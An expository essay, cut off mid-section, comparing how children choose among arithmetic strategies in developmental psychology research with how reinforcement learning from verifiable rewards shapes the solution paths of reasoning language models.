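# Strategy Choice in Children and in Reasoning Models

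## What a strategy is, and how reasoning models are trained

Strategy choice is the selection of one procedure, out of several that would work, for solving a problem. Developmental psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in children learning arithmetic, who know several ways to add two numbers and keep using them side by side for years. Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward, to get language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models can also reach the same answer by more than one route. Children find out which ways of adding tend to be quick and right, and models are rewarded for correct answers during training, so both get feedback from outcomes. Do children and models then end up with similar sets of methods, and do they make similar mistakes in choosing among them?

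### Three ways to add 3 and 6

A child can solve 3+6 in several ways. One is to count from one, by putting up three fingers, then six more, and counting them all from 1 to 9. Another is to start at the larger number and count up by the smaller, thinking "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy because the number of steps equals the smaller (the minimum) of the two numbers. The child may also just remember that 3+6 is 9, which is called retrieval. Counting from one takes nine counts here, the min strategy takes three, and retrieval takes none. The two counting methods are backup strategies, slower procedures that children use when they don't trust their memory.

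Another strategy is decomposition, in which a child works from a neighbouring fact (4+6 is 10, so 3+6 is 9). *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time* lists the strategies in the order they usually appear: guessing, counting everything, counting on from the first number, the min strategy, and then decomposition and retrieval.

A strategy is one of several procedures a solver could have used to reach an answer to a given problem. A child who can only count from one has a procedure but no strategy in this sense, because the child has no alternative. The definition deliberately leaves out awareness, since people can select and carry out a strategy without being conscious of it, as Luwel and Verschaffel (2008) point out in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*. We can therefore use the term for a language model without first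 settling whether anything in the model deliberates.

### Four things that can change

Luwel and Verschaffel work with a scheme that the psychologists Lemaire and Siegler proposed in 1995, which splits strategy use into four dimensions.

Repertoire is the set of strategies a solver uses. It grows when a child who has always counted from one discovers the min strategy. Frequency is how often the solver uses each strategy. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* reports average estimates of 47% retrieval, 44% counting and 10% decomposition for the children it studied. Efficiency is the speed and accuracy with which a solver carries out a given strategy. A child who needs five seconds for "6, 7, 8, 9" in one year and two seconds in the next has become more efficient, even if she uses each strategy as often as before.

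Selection, which Lemaire and Siegler call adaptivity, is how well the choices fit the problems and the solver's abilities. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) gives the example of 9+1 and 5+5. On 9+1, the min strategy takes one count, while counting from one takes ten. On 5+5, the min strategy only halves the number of counts, and young children find it harder to start counting in the middle of the number sequence than at the beginning, so the advantage can vanish. Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy more on 9+1 and count from one more on 5+5.

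The scheme also separates execution errors from selection errors. A child who counts "6, 7, 8" on 3+6 and answers 8 has made an execution error, because she chose a suitable method but carried it out incorrectly. A child who knows the min strategy but counts from one on 2+23 has made a selection error, even if she gets 25.

### From stages to overlapping waves

When Siegler asked young children how they had solved each math problem, most reported at least three approaches. Psychologists used to describe development as a series of stages, with one way of thinking for each age. KQED's *how students make progress in learning* compares this view to a staircase. In the stage account of addition, first and second graders count up from the larger number, and children past third grade remember the answer. Siegler called such accounts "clean and appealing" but too simple.

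His alternative is the overlapping-waves account. On a graph with age along the bottom, each strategy has a curve showing the share of problems on which a child uses it. Each curve rises, and most later fall as better methods spread. At almost any age, several curves are well above zero. Children discover new strategies from time to time, and a child who has just found a better method may go back to an older one for a while. Strategies can vary even on a single problem. According to *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, a five-year-old's choice sometimes depended on the numbers and sometimes changed when the same problem was repeated.

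On the stage view, a clumsy solution shows which stage a child has reached, but on the waves view the child may know a better strategy and have failed to choose it. The useful question is then how children choose. According to Siegler, a child associates each strategy with the speed and accuracy it has produced, both on that problem and on problems in general, and uses the strategies with better records more often. This process requires no inner supervisor, and computer simulations built on it behave much as children do.

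### Training a reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A base model has learned these probabilities from a very large body of text, and it mostly continues whatever text comes before.

Reasoning training starts from a base model, sometimes after a little further tuning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training as a loop that samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. Each complete sampled attempt is called a rollout. An automatic check, called the verifier, compares the final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is a computer program, and typically returns 1 for success and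 0 for failure. Lambert was part of the team that named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The best-known published example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though it is already old by the field's standards. The company trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Training rewarded correct final answers and a required layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

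Current training recipes have more parts. Lambert describes models from 2026 whose developers train separate specialists for different skills, with a lot of reinforcement learning for each, and then merge them. DeepSeek V4 had more than ten specialists. Developers still use the same loop to train each one.

### The update, in symbols and in words

Write $x$ for the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of a rollout. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which depends on the problem and the tokens so far. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward. The direction in which to change the parameters is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for whatever selects the actions, here the model), in the form that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses:

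$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely at that position. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the attempt turned out than an average one. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many problems and rollouts.

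DeepSeek used a variant known as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which computes the advantage of rollout $i$ by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Other algorithms estimate the advantage differently, but *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that they all raise the probability of tokens that lead to correct answers.

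If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A strategy that never appears in a rollout can't earn a reward, so training can reinforce only strategies that the model already uses at least occasionally.

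The other feature is that all the tokens in a GRPO rollout share one advantage, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) counts among the method's main limitations. A rollout that picks an excellent method and then slips in a multiplication gets the same penalty as one that picks a hopeless method. A correct rollout with several pointless detours earns full credit for the detours. So selection errors and execution errors arrive mixed together, and only the average over very many rollouts can pull them apart. (An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate a separate value for each token, which helps to the extent that the estimates are good.)

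### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually score these models by pass@1, the probability that a single sampled attempt is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If one attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Over a set of problems, the two scores can move in opposite directions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, illustrate this with a Problem A and a Problem B. Training makes the correct path to A much more likely, and the correct path to B drops out. With invented numbers:

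| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is six times better on a single try. But given 64 tries, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A.

This happens in real training runs. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must use three or four given numbers to reach a target number. Between step 50 and step 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%.

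Measuring pass@k takes some care. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives results that are consistently too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard remedy is to sample $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains at least one of them:

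$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When k is large, a bad chain of reasoning in mathematics may also reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked a sample of the chains by hand.

Pass@k is at best an indirect measure of repertoire, though. It counts problems solved, so a model that solved every problem the same way would get a perfect score.

### How far the comparison with children goes

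The RLVR loop resembles how children learn in Siegler's theory, because in both, whatever worked becomes more likely. *A Small Math Model* (2025) recasts Siegler's theory in an architecture modelled on language models, on the grounds that children, like those models, build up probabilities over possible answers to a problem.

Children and reasoning models may also differ in how they come to choose strategies. In Siegler's account, speed matters, and counting to 25 on one's fingers is tedious. Under a plain RLVR reward, a correct answer gets the same reward after 20,000 tokens as after 200. Some developers add a length penalty, but it isn't part of the basic method. A child also builds a repertoire from very little, while a base model has already learned from an enormous amount of other people's written working, so reinforcement learning may have more strategies to remove than to add.

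Another difficulty is that "strategy" has at least three meanings in writing about models. One is a solution path. For example, one can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 by computing 4×7+5−9 or 4×9−5−7, and these differ in much the same way as counting from one differs from the min strategy. Zhou and Li list every such path for each puzzle and group them by their first number and operation.

"Strategy" can also mean a style of reasoning. The "reasoning strategies" in *DeepSeek-R1* are habits such as reflecting on earlier steps and exploring alternative solutions, which a model can use on almost any solution path. The word can also mean the amount of reasoning, measured by how many tokens the model writes before it answers. Some developers let the user set this directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, have low, medium and high effort settings. Of these meanings, amount fits the psychologists'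 definition least well, because a quantity is not a procedure. The closest parallel in children is probably the choice between answering from memory and working out the sum.

Changes in the length, style and solution paths of a model's responses are easy to confuse. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. These changes in length and style don't show whether the model gained any solution path that its base model lacked. Yue and colleagues tested this on other models and found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solution paths.

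## Trial-by-trial records of children solving problems

For about fifteen years, the evidence for the stage account of addition came from solution times. If first and second graders always use the min strategy, each extra unit in the smaller number requires one more count, so their solution times should rise in a straight line with that number. Studies found this pattern in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and for individual children as well as groups.

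In 1987 Siegler timed children as they solved addition problems and also asked them how they had solved each one. Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line again. But the children reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials, as Siegler recounted a year later. On the rest they described four other approaches.

Children could be wrong about which strategy they used, so Siegler sorted the solution times by reported strategy. When children reported the min strategy, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the unsorted data. When they reported any other strategy, it accounted for less than 40%, a difference that made-up reports would be unlikely to produce.

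### Why the averages misled

How can a model fit the averages so well when it describes about a third of the trials? The other strategies also contribute to the slope. Children retrieve most often when both numbers are small and count from one mainly when both are large, so a bigger smaller number means less of the fastest strategy and more of the slowest. Here is an invented child who retrieves in 2 seconds and uses the min strategy on 36% of trials throughout:

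| Problem | Retrieval | Min strategy | Counting from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5+1 | 54% (2 s) | 36% (3 s) | 10% (7 s) | 2.9 s |
| 5+2 | 44% (2 s) | 36% (4 s) | 20% (8 s) | 3.9 s |
| 5+3 | 34% (2 s) | 36% (5 s) | 30% (9 s) | 5.2 s |
| 5+4 | 24% (2 s) | 36% (6 s) | 40% (10 s) | 6.6 s |

A straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the last column. The only trace of the mixture is the slope, which is about 1.3 seconds per count when this child really needs 1 second, and a researcher who didn't already know the child's counting speed would have no reason to be suspicious. Studying one child at a time doesn't help, because each child mixes strategies too. (The same caution applies to a model's average response length over many rollouts, which may describe none of them.)

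### Catching a discovery

Sorting trials by strategy shows what children know at one moment, but not how they acquire a new strategy. To study how they do, Siegler and his graduate student Eric Jenkins ran a microgenetic study, which records every trial over many sessions while children's thinking is changing. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy and gave them seven addition problems a session for about 30 sessions. After each problem, they asked the child how he or she had solved it, then classified the strategy using the child's explanation and a videotape.

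Most of the children discovered the min strategy without anyone teaching it, some within five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. Some noticed that they were doing something new and that it saved work. Others did not notice, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

The children seem to have discovered the min strategy in small steps, which Jones and VanLehn (1991) describe in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*. In its fullest form, counting from one on 2+3 means counting out two fingers, then three, then all five again. All the children in the study found the shortcut of keeping a single running count, "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", while putting the fingers up. Some then began with the larger number. From there, a child only has to skip counting up to the larger number to be using the min strategy.

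Jones and VanLehn report that Siegler and Jenkins looked for evidence that children discovered the min strategy because they were stuck, and found none. According to many theories of learning, getting stuck is what leads people to look for a new method. But children first used the min strategy on problems such as 4+1 and 5+2, and some had already solved the same problem by an older method. They took longer than usual on the discovery trial and on the trials just before it, but their error rates did not suggest that these problems were especially hard. Siegler and Jenkins suggested that getting stuck matters mostly when the old strategy gives wrong answers, and that children may find a merely quicker strategy for other reasons. Saving effort could have been one such reason here, since a correct answer earned the same gold star whichever strategy the child used.

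Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, reports that over the 30 sessions the children invented several legitimate ways of adding and no illegitimate ones, such as counting the first number twice. Apparently they understood enough about addition to reject a faulty procedure before using it.

Most children rarely used the min strategy even after discovering it. Siegler and Jenkins then introduced problems such as 24+3 and 2+23, which are very hard to solve by counting from one but easy with the min strategy. Within two sessions, the min strategy's share of all trials that involved counting rose from 15% to 65%. It stayed high when the experimenters returned to ordinary problems like 7+4.

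The published accounts of this study disagree on two points. Siegler's 1988 report has 7 of 9 children discovering the strategy, while Jones and VanLehn, working from the 1989 book, have 7 of 8. Siegler wrote the earlier report while the study was still running, so the final analysis may have left one child out. More importantly, Siegler thought in 1988 that the large-number problems strongly promoted both discovery and use of the strategy, but according to the book, they increased use only among children who had already discovered it and didn't lead the others to it. The book's account is probably more reliable, though Jones and VanLehn quote from it six problems on which children first used the strategy, and one of them is 1+24, which includes a large number.

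The sample of eight or nine children is too small to rely heavily on the proportions. The children also solved about 200 problems in a few months and explained each one, unlike most five-year-olds learning to add. But the study does show that a child can find a better strategy, get the right answer with it, and still not use it much.

### Multiplication over a school year

Lemaire and Siegler (1995), in *4 Aspects of Strategic Change*, tested French second graders three times during the year they learned single-digit multiplication. The children became faster and more accurate. Because the researchers also recorded the children's strategies, they could trace this improvement to changes in all four parts of their scheme, from repertoire to selection.

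However, at all three tests the children used several strategies, retrieved answers most often on the same classes of problems, and fell back on repeated addition (8+8+8 for 3×8) for the hardest ones. Differences between individual children were also stable. Three tests in a year are too few to observe a child discovering a strategy, but they show that the mixture of strategies persists and isn't just a brief transition between two orderly stages.

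An overlapping-waves graph for a whole class doesn't show whether individual children mix strategies. If every child switched overnight from repeated addition to retrieval, but on different dates, the class's curves would still rise and fall gradually and overlap for months. Researchers therefore have to follow individual children. In *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning*, van der Ven, Boom and colleagues (2012) tested 98 children weekly for eight weeks and fitted a latent growth model, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each child. Their results supported the overlapping waves.

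Children who began with more mature strategies, or moved towards them faster, tended to be more accurate. Working memory, the capacity to hold and work with information for a few seconds, predicted both. Van der Ven and colleagues had expected this, because a child who loses track of 3×8 while adding up the eights is unlikely to connect the problem with 24. The data fit that explanation, but they are correlations, and children with good working memory may differ in other ways.

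### Using a shortcut before being able to report it

The children who started at the larger number but said they had started at one raise the question of whether a child can discover a strategy without knowing it. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, tested this with inversion problems, which have the form A+B−B. On 18+16−16, a child can add 16 and then subtract it, or see that the 16s cancel and answer 18. Some children do something in between, counting up on their fingers and then putting all the added fingers down at once.

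On inversion problems, second graders take much longer to add and subtract than to say the first number, so the researchers could infer a child's method from a single solution time. They also had the child's explanation on every trial. If a child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that no adding or subtracting had been needed, they classified the trial as a shortcut. If the child was just as fast but claimed to have worked the sum out, they classified it as an unconscious shortcut. Few trials were ambiguous, since 92% of solution times were either under about 4 seconds or over 8.

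Researchers tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions. In four of the sessions, the blocked group got 20 inversion problems, while the mixed group got 10 inversion problems and 10 standard problems of the form A+B−C. In the fifth and seventh sessions, both groups got the same mixture, and the last session tested transfer to new kinds of problem.

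Siegler and Stern expected a strategy's activation to grow with use, so that children would use it before they became aware of it and could report it. They also expected blocked practice to speed this up. Both predictions were correct. Nearly 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it. Solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unconscious shortcut to under 3 seconds. Children in the blocked group used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of the three trials before they first reported it, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole.

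A lack of words probably doesn't explain why the children failed to report the insight at first. In the blocked group, 80% reported it within five trials of first using it, and their vocabulary can't have grown much in that time. They might still have been dimly aware of it earlier. "Unconscious" here means only that the child answered quickly and gave the wrong explanation, and a child who was dimly aware of skipping the sum might still recite the method taught at school when an adult asks. Even then, the child's report of the method would be wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on such reports.

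### Relapse and overextension

Siegler reports that children in the blocked group were using the shortcut consistently by the end of the session in which they discovered it. At the start of the next session, a week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four trials, and the rest had gone back to calculating. By the end of that session, more than 90% were using it again. The shortcut was still in their repertoire, so their initial failure was in selecting it.

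Blocked practice also led children to overuse the shortcut. Children from the blocked group applied it more often both to transfer problems of the form A−B+B, where it works, and to those of the form A+B+B, where it doesn't. For example, a child who answers 18 instead of 50 to 18+16+16 has made a selection error.

This could happen because "say the first number" is right every time in a session made up entirely of inversion problems, so a child who checks nothing does as well as one who understands why the 16s cancel. In a mixed session, that rule fails on every standard problem. But the result doesn't prove that the blocked children had learned the rule. They had also used the shortcut more, and in Siegler and Stern's theory, a more active strategy comes up more readily on anything that looks similar. Either way, the children who had easier practice were worse at telling where the shortcut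 applied. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar problem in models, which a later section discusses.

### Does variety grow and then shrink?

The overlapping-waves account might lead one to expect a child's repertoire of strategies to grow as new ones come in and shrink as poor ones drop out. Alibali (1999) tested this in *How Children Change Their Minds*, using problems such as 3+4+5 = __+5. The answer is 7, but many children add all four numbers and write 17, or add the numbers on the left and write 12. She studied 143 third and fourth graders who had got all six of her first problems wrong.

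Alibali recorded the children's speech and gestures separately. A child might say that she added the 3, 4 and 5 while pointing to all four numbers, which Alibali counted as two strategies. After this pretest, one group got no help on three practice problems and another heard only whether its answers were right. Three more groups got the same feedback and a brief lesson, either on the principle that both sides must be equal, on an analogy with a seesaw, or on a procedure (5 is on both sides, so add the other two numbers). Then everyone solved six more problems.

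The average number of strategies fell slightly, from 2.48 to 2.24. The number rose for 27% of children and fell for 37%. Children who started with many strategies were more likely to drop some, as the expand-and-contract pattern predicts. But children who started with few were no more likely to add any, so the results matched only half the pattern. The session lasted about 40 minutes, so Alibali may have observed too little of the expansion.

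Some children changed strategies abruptly. Of the 117 who changed at all, 24% dropped every strategy they had used and took up new ones. This was most common in the procedure group, where nearly half the children did it. The long overlap between old and new strategies in Siegler and Jenkins's data may therefore be partly due to the task, since those children had to invent the new strategy themselves and their old one still gave right answers.

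Children taught the procedure didn't always learn what Alibali meant to teach. On a later written test, 91% of that group improved, against 36% of the seesaw group. But those who improved in the procedure group got only about 6 more problems right on average, compared with about 12 for those who improved in the seesaw group. Five children in the procedure group seem to have learned a different rule, "add the first two numbers". On 5+7+6 = 5+__, that rule gives 12 instead of 13. But it gives the right answer on the practice problems, where the blank came straight after the equal sign, so the children couldn't distinguish the two rules during practice, much as in the blocked group's inversion sessions.

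More variety isn't always progress, either. In an earlier experiment with 51 fourth graders, Alibali, McNeil and Perrott told some of the children to notice where the equal sign was (*What Makes Children Change Their Minds?*, 1998). Those children kept considering several strategies per problem while the others considered fewer, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. The children got no feedback on their answers, and almost all the new strategies they came up with were wrong.

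### How far to trust what children say

All these studies depend on identifying the strategy used on each trial, and most rely partly on children's own reports. For ordinary addition, these reports seem accurate. Siegler's solution times, sorted by reported strategy, support them, as do videotapes of children counting aloud or on their fingers. Siegler considers such reports valid from about age five and thinks that asking for them doesn't change what children do.

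The reports are least reliable just when a strategy is new. The children who misreported the min strategy and the unconscious shortcut were all in the middle of a discovery, which is also the moment microgenetic studies exist to observe. A researcher who went by reports alone would date many discoveries too late. Siegler and Stern avoided this by timing the answers and Alibali by watching the hands, but most tasks don't offer such a convenient second measure. (Researchers have a related difficulty with models' reports about themselves.)

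Asking children to explain their answers may also affect their strategies more than Siegler allows. In Alibali's untaught group, which got no feedback, 35% of the children showed a new strategy on the second test, but only in gesture. Alibali concluded that explaining one's answers is enough to bring out new strategies, although she noted that the children might have had them all along. If she is right, a study that collects hundreds of explanations partly produces the variety it records. A comparison group that solved the same problems without explaining them would help settle this.

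### Remembering or counting very fast?

Retrieval is the hardest strategy to verify. Children who count often move their lips or fingers, but those who remember an answer just give it and, if asked how they got it, say they knew it. Catherine Thevenot, Pierre Barrouillet and colleagues have argued that even adults may count to solve the smallest sums, using a procedure so practised that it takes a fraction of a second and feels like remembering. Chen and Campbell (2018) defended retrieval against this view, and Baroody (2018) in turn questioned how strong the case for retrieval was.

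Much of the argument is about why larger sums take longer. Supporters of retrieval offer several explanations: people meet larger sums less often, confuse them more easily with their neighbours, and made more counting mistakes on them as children, which left weaker memories of the right answer. On these accounts, times should keep rising as sums get bigger. If people instead count only on very small sums and remember the rest, times should rise at first and then level off.

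Bagnoud, Dewi, Thevenot and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems*, tested 133 children from first to fifth grade and 34 adults for the size effect, in which problems with larger numbers take longer to solve. At every age, problems with answers of 8, 9 and 10 took about equally long, leaving aside doubles such as 4+4 and problems containing a 1. They conclude that the usual explanations of the size effect need rethinking.

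The level stretch is hard to explain with the simplest retrieval account, but it doesn't show which children are counting. A first grader who used the min strategy on all of these problems would also have nearly flat times, even though she was counting on every one. The answer 8 comes from 6+2 and 5+3, which take 2.5 counts on average, and the answers 9 and 10 each come from three problems that average 3 counts. The researchers also didn't sort the times by strategy, so their averages have the same weakness that Siegler found in 1987.

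Bagnoud and colleagues' results for doubles fit the traditional account better. In first grade, children took longer on larger doubles, as they would if they were counting. There was no such increase from third grade on, which suggests that the children by then remembered the answers.

If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right about the smallest sums, some of what researchers record as retrieval is really counting that has become very efficient, and figures like the 47% average for retrieval are too high. The top wave on the graph would then change. This wouldn't affect the evidence that children move back and forth between counting from one and the min strategy, because an observer can often hear which number a child starts from.

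## Experiments on how well children's choices fit the problem

A record of every trial shows which strategy a child used, but not how well she would have done with a different one, so it can't show whether she chose well. Comparing her average times for each strategy doesn't solve this, because she used the strategies on different problems.

Suppose a child solves 20 easy sums and 20 hard ones, some by counting and some by decomposition. With these invented times, decomposition is faster for her on both kinds:

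| | Easy sums | Hard sums | Average when she chooses | Average if she used it on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 18 sums (3 s each) | 2 sums (8 s each) | 3.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Decomposition | 2 sums (2 s each) | 18 sums (5 s each) | 4.7 s | 3.5 s |

Counting looks more than a second faster in her free choices only because she uses it for easy sums. She would do better if she stopped counting altogether. Averages over a group of children can mislead in the same way. Luwel and Verschaffel point out that a strategy will look more efficient than it is if the most able children prefer it.

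### Imposing each strategy in turn

*Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method, which removes this bias. Participants first solve a set of problems, choosing freely among a few strategies. They then solve the same or equivalent problems with each strategy in turn, using only that strategy throughout. In these no-choice conditions, participants use every strategy on both easy and hard problems, so researchers can compare the strategies' times and errors fairly. The free-choice condition comes first so that having just been made to use a strategy can't influence participants' choices.

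Siegler and Lemaire tested 20- and 70-year-olds, who multiplied large numbers in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. The best predictor of how often people chose a strategy on a problem was that strategy's advantage in speed and accuracy, though features of the problem had some further influence. People did better when they could choose their strategy than when they couldn't.

### Computing a fit score

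Luwel and Verschaffel used the method with a counting task. Participants saw a 7-by-7 grid and had to say how many green blocks it contained, as quickly and accurately as possible. They could count the blocks, or count the empty squares and subtract that number from 49, which saves a lot of counting when the grid is nearly full.

With $n$ blocks in the grid, adding takes longer as $n$ grows and subtracting takes less time. The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's times in each no-choice condition:

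$$T_{\text{add}}(n) = a_1 + b_1 n \qquad\qquad T_{\text{sub}}(n) = a_2 - b_2 n$$

The lines cross at

$$n^* = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{b_1 + b_2}$$

and with more blocks than this, subtracting is faster for that person. The researchers then estimated from the free-choice times the number of blocks, $s$, at which the person really switched to subtracting. The fit score is the distance $|s - n^*|$, so a lower score means a better fit.

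Suppose a hypothetical child needs $2 + 0.5n$ seconds to add and $32 - 0.5n$ seconds to subtract on a grid with $n$ blocks. The two strategies take her equally long at 30 blocks. If she doesn't switch to subtracting until 40, her score is 10, and on a grid with 39 blocks she spends 21.5 seconds adding when subtracting would take 12.5. A classmate who also switches at 40, but whose strategies take equally long at 39 blocks, scores 1 because her choices fit her own skills much better.

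Luwel and Verschaffel tested 25 third graders, 20 sixth graders and 37 university students. On average, third graders who used both strategies switched to subtracting at about 40 blocks, although it was faster for them from about 30. The average fit score was 10.7 in third grade, 9.1 in sixth grade and 4.1 at university. The difference between third and sixth graders wasn't quite statistically significant, so most of the improvement seems to come after sixth grade.

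However, the third graders' score is hard to interpret. It leaves out the 40% who never subtracted, and who may not have thought of doing so. It also treats the faster strategy as the better one, which is reasonable only if subtracting is no less accurate. When third graders had to subtract, their answers were off by 1.87 blocks on average, compared with 0.48 when they had to add. So a child who keeps adding up to 40 blocks may be trying to avoid errors. The students were about equally accurate with both strategies, so the score is fairer to them.

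The no-choice times also make it possible to give children feedback on their choices. Luwel and Verschaffel describe an experiment with 120 Greek pupils in their first year of secondary school, 40 each with low, average and high IQ scores. After each trial, half the pupils learned how far off their answer was. The others learned whether their strategy had been a suitable one, judging by the earlier no-choice results. At first, none of the low-scoring pupils and half of the average ones used subtraction. With feedback on their strategy, all of them used it within a single session. With feedback on their answers, only 60% of the low-scoring pupils and 55% of the average ones did. (Plain RLVR gives a model only this kind of feedback.)

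### Suiting the problem and suiting the child

A strategy choice can suit the numbers in a problem but not the child solving it. *Is counting hindering learning?* (2020) uses "flexible" only for choices that suit the problem and "adaptive" only for choices that suit the child's own speed and accuracy.

In multi-digit subtraction, a child can solve 614−596 by taking away 500, then 90, then 6, or by adding up from 596, first 4 to reach 600 and then 14 to reach 614. Adding up seems less suited to 734−47, because the numbers are far apart. In most earlier studies, children could choose their method freely and hardly ever reported adding up. They might not have known how, might have been bad at it, or might have preferred the method they had learned at school.

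Researchers in Flanders used the choice/no-choice method and analysed results from 63 sixth graders whose schools had taught subtraction only by taking away. Before the test, they showed the children both taking away and adding up. On problems with a small difference, the children took 7.6 seconds when they had to add up and 16.7 seconds when they had to take away. On problems with a large difference, both methods took just under 21 seconds.

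When the children could choose freely, they added up on an average of 3.7 out of 5 small-difference problems and 1.7 out of 5 large-difference ones, so their choices suited the problems. Children also added up more often the more time it saved them, with a correlation of 0.55. But how often they added up had zero correlation with how much it improved their accuracy. One likely reason is that the experimenter never told the children whether their answers were right, so they could notice that a method was slow but not necessarily that it was giving wrong answers.

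The study doesn't show that children would add up without prompting, since the demonstration may have given them the idea. It also allowed only one version of each method. Lemaire and Brun found in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* that third and fifth graders used nine strategies for sums such as 34+68. Younger children tended to rely on one or two, while older children used more. Testing all nine by the choice/no-choice method would require a lot of arithmetic from young children, because each strategy needs its own no-choice condition.

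Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, note that a short list of permitted strategies may leave out the child's best one. In two experiments, each with about 160 Italian third and fifth graders, they let children solve problems such as 34−18 by any method. The children either described their method or picked it from a longer list. Third graders were more likely to count or work column by column from the right than fifth graders, who more often remembered answers or broke the numbers up from the left. Children of both ages used every strategy, and their choices varied with the difficulty of the problem and with whether it was written across or down the page. We can't tell from these data whether a third grader who counted would have done better with another method.

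### Counting from need and counting from caution

*Is counting hindering learning?* reports a test of 166 third and fourth graders in Melbourne on single-digit sums. By that age, schools expect children to remember most of the answers or derive them from facts they know. But 53 of the children often used the min strategy, on 38% of trials on average, and they were accurate with it.

To see whether these children were choosing badly, the researchers gave them the same sums again with only three seconds for each, which left little time to count. Their accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so counting was probably a sensible choice for most of them. But the 58% may understate what they could remember, because when children were free to choose, correct retrieval took 2.4 seconds on average and sometimes more than three.

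A strategy that suits a child's present skills may not help her much in the long run. The accurate counters averaged 35% on a test of recognising shortcuts in multi-digit addition, compared with 62% for children who never counted. This doesn't prove that counting held them back, since something else could have caused both the counting and the lower scores.

Siegler used the term "perfectionists" for people who use backup strategies even when they could remember the answer. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* (2006) identifies a group of perfectionists among undergraduates. They successfully retrieved answers much less often when they were free to choose a strategy than when they had to retrieve. Another group, the "not-so-good retrievers", remembered fewer answers in both conditions. It would be hard to tell a perfectionist from someone with a poor memory for sums from free choices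 alone, since both rely heavily on backup strategies. The Melbourne counters may also include a few perfectionists, because an average drop in accuracy doesn't mean that every child's accuracy dropped.

Perfectionism is a selection error if the aim is speed, but checking by counting is reasonable if a wrong answer is much worse than a slow one.

### Giving up on a poor strategy

Children can also switch strategies partway through a problem. Ardiale and Lemaire (2013), in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, tested whether children do this when they have started with the worse strategy. The researchers asked 122 French children to estimate sums by rounding both numbers down or both up. For 23+49, which is 72, rounding down gives 60 and rounding up gives 80, so rounding up is better.

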